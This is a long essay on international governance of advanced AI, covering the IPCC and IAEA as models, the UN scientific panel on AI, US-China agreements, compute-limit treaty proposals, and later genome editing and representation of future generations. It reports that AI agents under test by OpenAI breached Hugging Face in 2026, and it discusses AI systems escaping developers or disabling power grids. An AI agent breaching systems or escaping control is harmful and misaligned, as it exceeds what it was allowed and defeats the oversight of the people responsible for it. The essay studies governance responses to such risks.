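The proposed "IPCC for AI" and "IAEA for AI" would be different kinds of institution. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), a scientific assessment panel, reports to governments on what researchers know, but it cannot order any country to burn less coal. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) sends inspectors to check that countries are not diverting nuclear material to weapons.

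In a broad sense, a treaty body is an organisation that countries use to set rules, check that members follow them or respond when they don't. Few do all three. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), for example, can report violations it finds to the UN Security Council, which can impose sanctions. The International Civil Aviation Organization sets aviation safety standards, and countries enforce them by closing their airspace to flights from places that fall short.

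### How the IPCC works

The World Meteorological Organization and the UN Environment Programme founded the IPCC in 1988. Its 195 member governments control its budget and procedures, but unpaid scientists write its reports. The scientists assess published research and do no new research for the reports.

Governments first approve an outline. They and observer organisations then nominate authors, and a bureau of scientists elected by the governments chooses among the nominees, aiming for a range of expertise and regions. The authors write one draft for outside experts to review and a second for experts and governments, and they must respond to every comment. Finally, government delegates meet the authors and agree on the summary for policymakers line by line. They also accept the much longer full report, but without negotiating its wording. One recent assessment had 234 authors from 66 countries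 and drew on 14,000 papers, according to Ho and colleagues.

Any change to an IPCC summary has to be consistent with the full report, so governments can remove an awkward finding more easily than they can insert a false one. In 2014, for example, delegates cut charts of emissions by country income group from a summary, although the charts stayed in the full report. But governments find the approved text hard to dismiss later, because their own delegates agreed to it.

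The procedure is slow. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN’s AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*, Tony Oweke, who negotiated on AI at the UN for a bloc of 134 developing countries, says an IPCC cycle takes six to seven years. He adds that approval has become harder as climate change has become more politicised.

Line-by-line approval would probably work worse for AI than for climate science. Climate scientists have a large, established discipline, which helps them resist a government that wants a convenient answer. Ho and colleagues point out that research on the risks of advanced AI is not backed by a comparable discipline, and that experts still disagree about whether AI could cause extinction at all. AI companies also hold much of the evidence. Climate researchers can measure ocean temperatures themselves, but outside researchers can study an unreleased AI system only if its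 developer lets them.

### Four institutions for advanced AI

Ho and colleagues describe four possible international institutions for AI. Three of the eleven authors worked at Google DeepMind and one at OpenAI, so some had a stake in how intrusive such institutions would be. Ho and colleagues are nevertheless frank about the weaknesses of all four institutions.

A Commission on Frontier AI would resemble the IPCC, bringing experts together to assess the opportunities and risks of advanced AI. It could also organise conferences and publish research agendas to fill gaps in the science. Its members would have to be expert enough to follow work at the leading companies and come from enough countries for governments to trust them. These aims can conflict because most people with direct experience of the most advanced systems work in a few places.

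An Advanced AI Governance Organization would set safety standards and help countries apply them. It might also monitor compliance, by anything from reading countries' own reports to inspecting large data centres. Standards take a long time to negotiate, and one of the most advanced models may be out of date and available to everyone within a year. To give countries a reason to join, members could refuse to import AI from countries without a certificate, much as they close their airspace to unsafe airlines, or could reserve computing power for one another.

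A Frontier AI Collaborative would buy or develop advanced AI and share it with countries that companies serve badly. It might work like Gavi, the partnership that helps poor countries get vaccines. Access alone would do little for a country without reliable electricity or trained staff. The larger difficulty is that a powerful general-purpose system can help a hospital in one country and a weapons programme in another. Ho and colleagues suggest that members might have to accept safety rules to get access, which would give countries a reason to do so. But if the Collaborative developed systems close to superintelligence, it could cause the catastrophe that the rules were meant to prevent.

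An AI Safety Project would be a joint laboratory, similar to the particle-physics centre CERN, where leading researchers would work on making AI reliable and hard to misuse. Companies might refuse to share their most valuable models for study because a visitor could copy one. Some tests require only sending a model questions, but research on its internal workings requires access to the model itself, though perhaps not the latest version. The Project might also draw safety researchers away from the companies where they are most needed.

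Of the four, only the Governance Organization could stop a dangerous project. Governments could join the other three and contribute experts, money and computers without giving up any freedom to build what they liked. This may explain why governments have agreed on reports and meetings more easily than on rules.

### What exists now

After a summit at Bletchley Park in England in November 2023, governments backed an international report on the safety of advanced AI. It was led by the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, a co-author of Ho's paper. The first full edition of the International AI Safety Report, written by 96 experts, came out in January 2025. Thirty countries, the UN, the European Union and the OECD nominated an advisory panel, but the writers had the final say over the text. They published two shorter updates that autumn because important results were appearing between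 editions. A second full report followed in February 2026.

The UN now also has a permanent panel, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which the General Assembly created in August 2025. The Assembly later appointed forty members, who serve in a personal capacity. They come from 37 countries, according to The National's *UN warns AI is advancing faster than science and regulation* (2026), and serve three-year terms, according to The Standard's *UN report sees enormous potential benefits and big risks from AI*. Bengio and Maria Ressa, a journalist from the Philippines, co-chair the panel. Its mandate is to write yearly reports that are relevant to policy but don't prescribe it, and shorter briefs on urgent subjects. The reports inform the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a UN meeting where governments exchange views but do not make binding rules.

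The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI published its first report, the *Preliminary Report*, on 1 July 2026, five days before the first Global Dialogue opened in Geneva. According to the report's web page, its central warning is that safeguards cannot keep pace with AI's growing capabilities. The page also describes a dilemma for governments, which need evidence to act but may get it too late. The report found that the United States has 75% of the computing power in the world's top 500 AI supercomputers and China has 15%. It also found that most countries, including rich ones, lack the expertise to assess the newest models. Those countries would depend on the panel far more than the United States or China would.

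In September the panel issued a brief on the breach of Hugging Face that summer by AI agents OpenAI was testing. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), a press release about the brief, defines loss of control as a situation in which people cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous AI system. In the release, Bengio said that researchers had long warned of three conditions: a goal the system's makers did not intend, the ability to pursue it, and an environment that allows it. He said all three had now come together in a real system. The panel did not predict a severe loss of control, but it refused to treat the uncertainty as evidence of safety.

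That is useful advice for a minister who thinks she can ignore a danger because she has heard it is unproven. She should still give a brief less weight than a full report because, as the Council on Foreign Relations notes, briefs go through less scientific scrutiny.

The UN panel is much more independent of governments than the IPCC is. In the negotiations, developing countries wanted governments to help guide the panel and have more say over nominations, but richer countries fiercely opposed any channel for political influence. The UN does not approve the panel's findings, so ministers can't strike out sentences, but they can disown a report more easily because none of them agreed to it. Companies could also put pressure on the panel, and Oweke counts four members whose main jobs are at large American technology firms.

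The panel's mandate excludes military AI. If a defence ministry built a superintelligence, the panel would be the body best placed to warn other governments, but it would have to interpret its mandate broadly to do so.

The Times of Israel's *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* (2026) reports that the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, called on governments at a summit in Barbados in November to develop a framework for managing AI risks within a year, "backed by independent and credible oversight". Guterres leaves office at the end of December, so his successor would have to pursue it. dpa-AFX's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global AI Safety Framework* reports that 18 heads of state and government and 11 AI leaders have signed a separate Paris Call for AI Security. President Emmanuel Macron of France wants companies to accept the call's principles before they can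 enter a market. This condition resembles the import restrictions that Ho and colleagues suggested, and it could work without a treaty if the markets were large enough.

### The problem of pace

Researchers often measure AI progress by the length of tasks that AI systems can complete, counted in the time a skilled person would need. Moon (2026), in *UN report says policymakers are struggling to keep up*, reports the UN panel's finding that the complexity of such tasks doubles every few months. Several other 2026 estimates, including one by the UK's AI Security Institute, put the doubling time for task length at about four months.

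If task length doubles every *d* months, it grows by a factor of 2^(*t*/*d*) over *t* months. With a doubling time of four months, it doubles three times a year, so if systems can do two-hour tasks when one annual report comes out, their successors can do sixteen-hour tasks when the next one does.

| Time between evidence and publication, or between reports | Doublings | Growth in task length |
|---|---|---|
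| Two months, roughly the UN brief on Hugging Face | 0.5 | 1.4 times |
| One year, the UN panel's main report | 3 | 8 times |
| Three years, a cycle of the UN-backed biodiversity panel | 9 | 512 times |
| Six years, a short IPCC cycle | 18 | about 262,000 times |

The lag is longer than the one in the table. If a yearly report includes no evidence from the four months before publication, it is sixteen months out of date by the time the next one replaces it, which is four doublings, or a factor of sixteen.

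The calculation depends heavily on the doubling time. If task length doubled every seven months, it would grow only about 3.3 times in a year. Even a fast trend may not last for six years. Task length also doesn't measure danger. A system that can work alone for sixteen hours is not eight times as likely to escape from its developer as one that can work for two. Some findings also last much longer than others. A list of the best models may be useless within months, but a finding that companies test their systems too late could remain true for years.

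A panel could keep its reports useful for longer by including conditional findings. For example, a panel that finds no current AI system can copy itself to outside computers could also list which safeguards would fail once a system could. This would give officials something to act on between reports without the panel prescribing a policy.

Rules can go out of date too, but a treaty can let its members update them. Under the Montreal Protocol of 1987, which phases out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, scientists regularly report on the atmosphere. A large enough majority of members can then tighten the limits on chemicals the treaty already covers, without ratifying a new agreement. An AI treaty could update its technical limits the same way. But ozone scientists had years between decisions, and governments might have to change an AI limit several times in the time they now take to arrange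 a summit.

### Washington and Beijing

A treaty on superintelligence would achieve little without the United States and China. In September 2026 Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to a regular dialogue on AI and a direct channel for reporting incidents. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' announcements. The wording is nearly the same, except that the White House wrote "Super Intelligence", Trump's preferred name for all AI, where Beijing wrote "AI". So the agreement doesn't show that either government has a policy on systems that exceed human ability.

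The incident channel could still prevent a disaster. If AI agents escaped from an American company and shut down part of China's electricity grid, Beijing might mistake this for an attack by the US government and retaliate. China would have less reason to retaliate if American officials could immediately explain what had happened and help stop the agents. According to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026), the two countries also agreed to speed up work on communication in military crises.

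US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on 10 November that the US and China expected to exchange good practice in testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Shared tests would help both countries even if they remained rivals, since neither gains from releasing a system that its own developers can't control. But a detailed test for dangerous abilities can reveal how to build them, so each country has a reason to keep its best tests to itself.

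Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xi said the two countries should ensure that AI always remains under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). The same day, Trump told a summit of Pacific leaders that the United States opposed global regulation of AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). On 20 November, he announced that he and Xi would establish "joint guardrails", according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026), but he gave no details. He may see these positions as compatible because a deal between two leaders, unlike a global regulator, leaves each of them in charge.

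Bessent added that the presidents had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* points out that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance, or how much human involvement would be enough. An officer with ten seconds to approve a target chosen by software is involved in the decision but may not be able to judge it.

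By late November, the United States and China had a dialogue, a channel for incidents and several statements of intent, none of which limits what either country may build. The two were still competing. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department had restricted remote access to certain advanced chips, and China had objected.

### Agreements that would bind

The most detailed plan for a halt comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian group that has long warned that superintelligence could kill everyone. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), by Aaron Scher and colleagues, proposes a coalition led by the United States and China. Its members would ban training runs that use more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations and monitor smaller runs above a lower threshold. Outside estimates put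 the training of GPT-4, released in 2023, at about twenty times the limit. People could keep using existing AI systems that the coalition considered safe.

The plan relies on chips because inspectors can count them. Owners would have to submit to monitoring any cluster with more computing power than sixteen H100s, an Nvidia chip from 2022. If each H100 performs about 5 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, sixteen of them would take about four years to reach the limit of 10²⁴ operations. Somebody with a small hidden cluster could therefore break the limit only very slowly.

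Inspectors need not be perfect if a secret project takes four years. With a 50% chance of finding it each year, they have about a 94% chance of finding it before it finishes (1 − 0.5⁴). If better methods let the project finish in one year, the chance falls to 50%. Better methods would also weaken the limit on computation. If researchers halved the computation needed for a given ability every year, then after ten years a legal project could achieve what would now take about a thousand times as much computation.

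Scher and colleagues would therefore also prohibit research that brings superintelligence closer or makes the agreement harder to verify. This ban follows from their aim, but it is the hardest part of the proposal to accept. Chip factories are easy to find, but a mathematician working on a better training method may need only a laptop, and only intrusive surveillance would reveal her work. Much of this research also makes ordinary AI cheaper and more useful. Scher and colleagues concede that governments do not yet have the political will for such an agreement and that technical progress could make it less effective.

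Jerome Glenn, who leads the Millennium Project, an international futures research network, wants governments to control the development of more capable AI without stopping it. His *Global Governance of the Transition to Artificial General Intelligence* (2025) argues that governments must regulate systems that could handle new problems across many fields about as well as people do, before superintelligence can develop from them. Each country would license developers under common international rules, and a UN agency would coordinate between countries. In 2025, an expert panel he chaired for a council of former General Assembly presidents made related proposals, including a UN convention and a system for certifying safe AI.

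Glenn's plan would preserve more of the benefits of AI, such as new medicines, than a limit on computation would, but it depends on safety tests that no licensing authority yet has for a system close to superintelligence. Counting chips to enforce a limit is far easier. A cautious government could reasonably start with the limit and move to licensing when good tests exist, although companies with large, idle data centres would press it to move early.

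Ho and colleagues note that countries may hesitate to join such agreements because others might secretly break the rules or because inspectors could expose state secrets. Negotiations on verifying the ban on biological weapons failed for similar reasons. Large AI projects are currently easier to monitor because they need huge numbers of chips from very few manufacturers. Automated monitoring might also confirm that a training run is within the limit without revealing its purpose to a rival.

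Treaties bind states, which then have to make their companies comply. Some lawyers have suggested making advanced AI systems legal persons, liable for the harm they cause. Chesterman (2026), in *From Slaves to Synths?*, argues that this would help companies avoid blame, because a machine that owns nothing cannot pay damages. For a similar reason, a treaty on superintelligence should keep humans responsible. If an AI system broke the treaty's limit and its owner claimed to have lost control of it, the state should still be held responsible for failing to prevent this.

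### Who could end a prohibition

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published the Statement on Superintelligence, which tens of thousands of people, including Bengio, have signed. It calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably" and "strong public buy-in". The signatories did not have to agree on who would decide whether these conditions had been met, but a treaty would have to specify this.

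The UN panel seems well suited to judging scientific consensus because it already requires broad agreement before it includes a finding, as Ressa told reporters, according to The National. But its members are supposed to describe the evidence without telling governments what to do. If a treaty automatically lifted a ban on superintelligence when the panel declared it safe, the panel would in effect be deciding to lift the ban. Companies and governments would then have strong reasons to influence who joined the panel.

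It is also unclear whose agreement counts. Suppose a treaty bans superintelligence until two-thirds of experts agree that it can be built safely, and a thousand experts vote. Of the 300 who work for AI companies, 95% say yes, as do 60% of the other 700. That makes 705 yes votes, so the ban ends. If the treaty excludes company employees because of their financial interest, the share falls to 60% and the ban remains. But those employees may know the systems best. And if people who consider the work too dangerous avoid the field, a vote among specialists will understate the doubts.

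A requirement of consensus favours whichever policy applies while experts disagree. Today developers may proceed unless governments act, so a panel that reports a danger only when nearly everyone accepts it favours developers. Under the Statement, disagreement would keep the ban in force. Supporters can argue that people can usually recover from waiting too long but not from extinction. Opponents can answer that a few stubborn experts could keep a valuable technology from billions of people for decades, and that some patients would die without medicines it might have produced.

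Public buy-in is even harder to certify. A majority of the world's people might oppose superintelligence while majorities in the United States and China supported it, or the reverse. Governments could consent for their countries by voting to lift the ban, but some governments aren't freely elected, and few voters elsewhere choose a government on this issue alone. An opinion poll would measure first reactions, so a better test might be whether support survives public deliberation.

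The treaty's member countries could keep the power to lift the ban and use experts only as advisers. A panel of experts would publish its safety assessment, including how many panelists disagreed and why. The countries would then vote, perhaps requiring both a large majority and the agreement of the countries with the most advanced AI. Everyone would know who had made the decision, though the vote wouldn't prove that the public had consented.

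### Genome editing and the missing body for cyborgisation

The World Health Organization (WHO) acted quickly on one kind of human enhancement, the editing of embryos' genes. In November 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose genes he had edited when they were embryos, to try to make them resistant to HIV. Within weeks the WHO formed an expert committee on human genome editing. In 2019 the committee said it would be irresponsible for anyone to proceed with clinical uses of heritable editing at that time.

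The final reports of the WHO's committee on human genome editing, published in July 2021, covered both heritable changes and changes that affect only the patient. The committee recommended an international register of studies, a way to report illegal or unsafe research, and help for countries without strong regulators. It tested its framework on imaginary cases, including one in which someone offers editing to improve athletic ability. The WHO can't punish anybody who ignores the advice. A register also works best when researchers are honest. He Jiankui entered his trial in a Chinese register only weeks before the news came out. A register would still help an ethics committee or a journal editor notice an unregistered study.

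Sheila Jasanoff and Benjamin Hurlbut, scholars of science and society, proposed a different institution a few months before He Jiankui's announcement. *A global observatory for gene editing* (2018) argued that scientists should not be the only ones to choose which questions the world discusses. If researchers ask only whether editing is safe, the public may never get to ask what it would mean for parents to design a child. The observatory would collect ethical and policy responses from many cultures, track where people agree and disagree, and hold regular meetings to bring them together. It would resemble an international deliberative council, and its founders later set up a version of it. Such an observatory widens the discussion but doesn't settle which view a government should follow.

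Cyborgisation appears to have no comparable international body, although UNESCO's recommendation on neurotechnology covers part of the subject. This is probably partly because no scandal has forced governments to create one. Most implants are treatments for people who badly want them, and a cochlear implant that fails harms one patient. Unlike a heritable genetic edit, an implant does not pass to the wearer's children. Cyborgisation is also harder to define than heritable gene editing. Regulators can identify an edited embryo, but a pacemaker, a hearing implant and a chip for opening doors have little in common beyond being implanted in the body.

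These reasons are good enough for today's implants but would be weaker for implants like Anna's, with software that adjusts her mood. A company in one country could send the same update to users in fifty others overnight. If the update made them all slightly easier to persuade, each national regulator might see only a small change in a few thousand people. Rival countries might also compete to give their soldiers or engineers memory implants.

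A shared register of implants in healthy people, with long-term follow-up and a duty to report software updates that affect mood or judgement, would let regulators compare their findings. The UN panel could begin sooner, because its first report already has a chapter on individual flourishing and autonomy. It could use one of its briefs to examine what happens when the AI system is partly inside the user. Neither step yet requires inspectors or a treaty.

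## Representatives of future generations and citizens' assemblies

Governments that negotiate a treaty on superintelligence answer, at best, to living people old enough to vote, and the experts who advise them answer to almost nobody. People not yet born have no say, and most living people have little say beyond choosing a government every few years. Reformers have proposed special representatives for future generations and citizens' assemblies for living people.

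### Speaking for people who cannot object

Unlike voters, people born in 2200 cannot tell today's representatives what they want or remove those who ignore them. Zwarthoed (2018), in *Political Representation of Future Generations*, concludes that their representative has to be a trustee, who uses her own judgement about her constituents' interests, and not a delegate, who follows their instructions. An orphan's guardian is also a trustee in this sense, but the orphan can grow up and take a dishonest guardian to court. People born in 2200 will have no such remedy, because their representative will have died before they were born.

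Zwarthoed proposes choosing the representative very carefully, as parents choose a nanny, so that she needs less supervision afterwards. Critics reply that living people would do the choosing. If they neglect the future they will choose badly, and if they already care about it they don't need a representative. But people who care about the future may still need one, because they can put off acting on it. Similarly, someone who wants to save but keeps spending has good reason to have her bank move money into savings every month.

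The two main arguments for giving future people a representative support different institutions. One appeals to justice between generations. If an advisory commission is enough to stop the living from ruining the planet, justice requires nothing more. The other appeals to the democratic principle that everyone whose interests a decision affects should have a part in making it. This supports giving future people a share of power, but if they outnumber the living by a thousand to one and each person counts equally, the living could never win a vote. Supporters therefore have to give future people a smaller share, and the principle does not specify how small it should be.

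### A vote that decides who the voters will be

Suppose a parliament has to decide whether to permit heritable enhancement, and Ruth represents the people who will be alive in 2200. If parliament permits it, those people will live for 150 years and care more about ideas than about raising families. If it doesn't, they will be much like people today.

| Parliament's choice | Who is alive in 2200 | Their opinion of the choice |
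|---|---|---|
| Permit | Enhanced people | Glad, and sorry for their ancestors |
| Prohibit | Unenhanced people | Glad, and relieved |

Ruth can't base her vote on what her constituents will want, because the vote determines who her constituents will be. Their later approval is also poor evidence that parliament chose well. Anna's implant raised the same problem, because people's contentment with a change can't justify it if the change made them content.

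Zwarthoed thinks a representative can rely on basic interests that people will have even in very different circumstances, such as clean air, safe water and nutritious food. These interests give Ruth enough reason to oppose a leaking waste dump. They help her much less with enhancement, since both populations would want clean air. She could also defend future people's ability to change course, which would mean opposing both a permanent ban and any irreversible programme. She might accept a ban that lapses after twenty years unless parliament renews it.

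But a temporary ban isn't neutral either. Someone who thinks enhanced lives would be far better will count every generation of delay as a great loss. Ruth has to take a position on that, and she should tell parliament that the position is her own, because she can't know whether her constituents would share it.

### Israel and Hungary

Israel's parliament, the Knesset, created a Commission for Future Generations in 2001. Its commissioner, the jurist Shlomo Shoham, could examine any bill, demand information and attach his opinion to legislation. According to the World Future Council (2016), the Commission could also initiate bills. Its strongest power was the right to take enough time to prepare an opinion, which let it delay a vote. NCSDs' *National Commission for Future Generations* cites the World Future Council's view that this amounted to an informal veto.

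Shoham rarely used his power to delay, and did so behind the scenes, because he knew that delays would antagonise everyone, according to the Foundation for Democracy and Sustainable Development's *Knesset Commission for Future Generations* (2017). The Knesset still closed the Commission after a single term, in 2006. Members objected to its cost and its interference in their work. One complained that it had failed to separate moral verdicts, which he thought were the legislators' job, from facts and a range of positions.

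Hungary's ombudsman for future generations began as a civil-society campaign. In 2000 the group Védegylet proposed a draft law, and when the political parties showed no interest, it helped set up a "shadow" ombudsman that worked as if the law had passed. Parliament voted almost unanimously to create the real office in 2007 and elected the first ombudsman, Sándor Fülöp, in 2008. *An Institution for a Sustainable Future* (Debisso and Szabó, 2021) gives a favourable account of this history, though Szabó once held the post.

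In 2012 a new constitution merged Hungary's separate ombudsmen into one office. The ombudsman for future generations became a deputy to the general commissioner, and Fülöp resigned, according to the Office of the Commissioner for Fundamental Rights' *The Role of the Ombudsman*. Converge, a research project, reported that the deputy had a staff of four and that the original office had limited influence on legislation.

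The constitution widened the ombudsman's remit but reduced his independence. He could now consider anything that affected future generations, including schools and public debt, but he depended on the commissioner to open an investigation or go to the Constitutional Court. Under *Act CXI of 2011*, the commissioner must do as the deputy proposes or explain the refusal to Parliament. Debisso and Szabó report that no commissioner refused to investigate. They take this as a sign of good cooperation, but it could also mean that deputies proposed only what they expected the commissioner to accept.

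One of the joint reports concerned the town of Ózd, which had shut off public water taps in the summer of 2013 because some poor families had not paid their bills. The commissioner and the ombudsman argued that everyone has a right to a minimum of drinking water. The cause was good, but it concerned living people who could complain for themselves rather than future generations. In 2022 an international body downgraded the parent office as a human rights institution for lack of independence, according to Amnesty International Hungary's *Persisting Failure to Step Up for Human Rights* (2025).

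### Wales and Finland

The Well-being of Future Generations Act 2015 requires public bodies in Wales to pursue a set of long-term goals, and the Welsh commissioner advises them, monitors them and can review their decisions. A body that rejects a recommendation must publish its reasons. According to an overview published by Hungary's Office of the Commissioner for Fundamental Rights, the Welsh office has about twenty staff, some on loan from other public organisations.

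The best-known test was a proposed motorway around Newport, which the first commissioner, Sophie Howe, publicly opposed. The Welsh government cancelled it in 2019 because of its cost and its effect on the environment. Her opposition may have helped, but the government was short of money and had enough reason to cancel the road anyway.

Finland's Committee for the Future consists of seventeen members of parliament. Parliament set it up in 1993 and made it permanent in 2000. Once in each parliamentary term, the government submits a report on the country's long-term future, and the committee replies. The committee also studies new technologies, but it rarely handles bills, so it has few chances to block legislation. Because its members are legislators, they cannot complain about outsiders interfering in their work, but they also face the same voters as the rest of parliament. It is hard to identify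 a law that would be different without the committee.

These four cases suggest that a body lasts longer if it does not delay legislation, though the sample is small and the causes differ. Only the Israeli commission fits the pattern well. In Hungary, the government reorganised all the ombudsmen at once. The constitution still requires somebody to protect the interests of future generations, which has preserved the post but not its independence.

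### Four reforms

In *Longtermist institutional reform*, the philosophers John and MacAskill (2020) hold that people who have yet to live matter just as much as the living, whom they may outnumber by thousands or millions to one. Governments neglect future people because officials lack information about distant effects, because officials care more about themselves and the people around them, and because elections reward benefits that arrive before the next vote. John and MacAskill propose four reforms, several of which address more than one of these causes.

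The first proposal is for research institutes inside government that report on long-term trends and the likely effects of policy. These institutes would set their own agenda, professional associations might choose the researchers, and legislators might have to reply to the reports. The American Office of Technology Assessment produced about 750 studies in 23 years, or about 33 a year, while the median national ethics committee produces two a year. In a 1990 survey, 91% of congressional staff rated the Office's reports useful or very useful. Congress stopped funding it five years later, so being useful is evidently not enough to keep such an office open.

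The second is a posterity impact assessment, modelled on the environmental assessments that developers write. Legislators would have to research and publish the long-term effects of any major bill they proposed, and in a stricter version they would also pay an insurance premium to cover the expected damage. John and MacAskill cite a British bill of 2020 that would have made public bodies look at least 25 years ahead. They would set no limit on how far ahead the assessment looks, and would not let officials discount a harm just because it is distant in time. At a discount rate of 1% a year, a death in 500 years counts for 1/1.01⁵⁰⁰, or about 0.7%, of a death today.

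John and MacAskill propose a futures assembly, a permanent citizens' assembly that would advise on behalf of future generations. It would have 50 to 250 members, who would serve for about two years on a salary like a legislator's, and it would choose its own subjects. Members would not need to raise campaign donations or win votes, but they could still favor people alive now, including themselves and their children. John and MacAskill have only indirect evidence that instructing members to think about the distant future would change how they vote.

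The fourth, which they call speculative, is an upper house of parliament for future generations, with members drawn by lot, some of them experts. Bills would need the approval of both houses. Members' pensions would depend on how well their decisions had turned out decades later, perhaps as judged by the members of the house at that time. Those later members would have a reason to judge fairly because they would expect a later house to judge them too.

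The pensions would reward attention to problems like public debt, but they would fail in the two hardest cases. If a decision caused human extinction, nobody would be left to cut the pension. A member who accepted a 1% risk of extinction for faster growth would collect a generous pension in the other 99% of cases. And a house that approved a treatment to make later generations easily pleased could expect those generations to judge it very favourably.

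John and MacAskill blame partisanship for the fate of the Israeli and Hungarian bodies, and they advise reformers to begin with modest institutions. Their advice is sound, but partisanship doesn't explain much, because the Hungarian vote was almost unanimous. The Israeli legislators seem to have resented an outsider telling them what was right, and they would have much more reason to resent an upper house with a veto.

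### Objections to a voice for the future

Living voters can object that a representative of future generations takes something from them. Suppose a government could spend €1 billion either on a hospital that saves 500 lives or on a programme that lowers the risk of extinction by one in 100 million. Counting only the 8 billion people alive now, the programme saves 80 lives on average, so the hospital is better. If the representative adds 800 billion future people, the programme saves 8,080 on average and is better than the hospital. The patients who would have used the hospital could fairly ask who gave the representative the right to overrule them.

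Even if representatives of future generations have only a few votes, they can decide close votes. Zwarthoed describes a plan by the philosopher Kristian Skagen Ekeli to reserve 5% of the seats in a legislature for representatives of the future, whom all citizens would elect with a second vote. In a parliament of 200 seats, these ten members would decide the outcome if the other 190 split 98 to 92. A majority of the ten could also delay a law they thought harmful, for two years or until the next election. A delay seems easier to justify than a veto because the living still have the last word, although Shoham's experience suggests that legislators dislike delays too.

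The mandate is also easy to capture, because future people cannot contradict anyone who claims to speak for them. An AI company could argue that each year without superintelligence costs future people enormous wealth, while its opponents could argue that superintelligence might prevent those people from existing. Ekeli expected established parties to set up sham parties for the future to win extra seats, and he wanted courts to stop them, which would mean courts deciding who may speak for future generations.

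A precise definition of future generations would help a little. Fodor (2013), in *Institutional Representation of Future Generations*, compared four national bodies and found that none had precisely defined the future generations it worked for. Israel's *Future Generations Commission Bill* (2021), a private members' proposal in the Knesset for a new commission, covers people not yet born who will belong to the country's population. This keeps a commissioner from counting young people who are already alive as her constituents. It also leaves out future foreigners, whom an Israeli decision about AI or a virus could harm just as much.

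The third objection is that nobody knows enough about the future. *Evaluation of longtermist institutional reform*, a forum post, gives the example of twentieth-century forecasts of overpopulation, which relied on abstract social science and turned out to be wrong. People who vaguely trusted farmers to grow more food were right. Meanwhile, governments in India and China had sterilised many people in the name of future welfare. The lesson is narrower than the post suggests, since vague optimism could be just as wrong about engineered viruses. But the example is a strong reason to limit a representative to measures that a later parliament can undo, which would rule out sterilisation.

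### Existential risk at the United Nations

Some representatives of future generations would have to work internationally, because human extinction would affect every country. Malta proposed a "guardian" for future generations before the 1992 Earth Summit in Rio de Janeiro. In 2024 the UN's members adopted a non-binding Declaration on Future Generations.

Boyd and Wilson (2020), in *Existential Risks to Humanity Should Concern International Policymakers*, searched the UN's digital library for mentions of existential risk. Of the 97 they found, 67 (69%) concerned nuclear war. Other existential risks, and existential risk as a general category, hardly appeared. They infer that the UN was giving these too little attention. They want member states to press for action on AI, synthetic biology, geoengineering and supervolcanoes, as states already do on nuclear war and asteroids. In their work on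 New Zealand, they have also argued for a national commissioner for extreme risks who would report to parliament.

A count of documents is a rough measure of attention. Nuclear weapons have had treaties and regular conferences for decades, and each conference adds documents to the count. Officials can work on pandemics for years without using the word "existential", and a search for that word would miss their work. The search is also out of date for AI, which now has its own UN panel. The argument still applies to supervolcanoes, which hardly any officials work on and which involve no rival governments or companies.

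### Who decides what counts as a risk

Specialists in existential risk often claim to act for future people. Two of them, Cremer at Oxford and Kemp at Cambridge, criticise their own field at length in *Democratising Risk* (2021). They object to what they call the "techno-utopian approach", which combines three beliefs: that enhanced or digital beings could live far better lives than humans do, that the best outcome is the one with the most total well-being, and that the distant future matters more than almost anything else.

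These beliefs affect which outcomes count as disasters. Under the philosopher Nick Bostrom's influential definition, humanity suffers an existential catastrophe if it never reaches technological maturity. Cremer and Kemp point out that, by this definition, people could live sustainably and equally for a billion years without major new technology and still be victims of a catastrophe. Many people would call that future a success. Ruth's problem with enhancement arises again here, because permanently ruling out posthuman life might be an existential catastrophe on Bostrom's view and a reasonable choice on another.

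Cremer and Kemp argue that what counts as an existential risk depends on values, that the people who define it hold unusual values, and that everyone bears the risks and the cost of preventing them. They conclude that a wider group of citizens should judge the field's recommendations before governments adopt them.

The first premise is true of a stagnant society but much less true of extinction, which almost everyone wants to avoid. Cremer and Kemp accept this and recommend studying the probability of extinction separately from the ethics of different futures. Their evidence for the second is weaker. They cite a survey in which 23.6% of philosophers favoured theories that judge acts by their consequences, and a 2007 survey of 760 members of a transhumanist association, 90% of them men. Neither survey sampled researchers on existential risk. The better evidence is that most of the field worked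 in Oxford, Cambridge or the San Francisco Bay Area and that a few very rich donors funded much of it.

The third premise is the strongest, because some of the remedies are frightening. Bostrom describes a world in which everybody wears a tag with cameras and microphones, and officials can send police or drones to prevent a catastrophe. Cremer and Kemp fear that a government could use the threat of extinction to justify almost any emergency power. They cite a study of natural disasters in which more people died where governments had more emergency powers, even after allowing for the disaster's severity. The correlation doesn't prove that the powers caused the deaths, but it is a reason not to assume that they save lives.

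Part of their complaint is out of date. In 2021 they asked why researchers so rarely proposed stopping dangerous technologies, especially AI. People who worry about extinction now draft treaties to halt its development. But some of those treaties would restrict what scientists may study, so the question of who consented to them has become more urgent.

Around 2000, physicists assessed whether a new particle collider might accidentally destroy the Earth. *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* objected that they had also used their own standards of acceptable risk. If they had shown that the chance was at most one in 50 million, the expected loss with 8 billion people alive would still be up to 160 lives. Physicists can calculate the probability, but they have no special knowledge of whether a discovery about matter is worth the risk.

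### Secrecy, difficulty and speed

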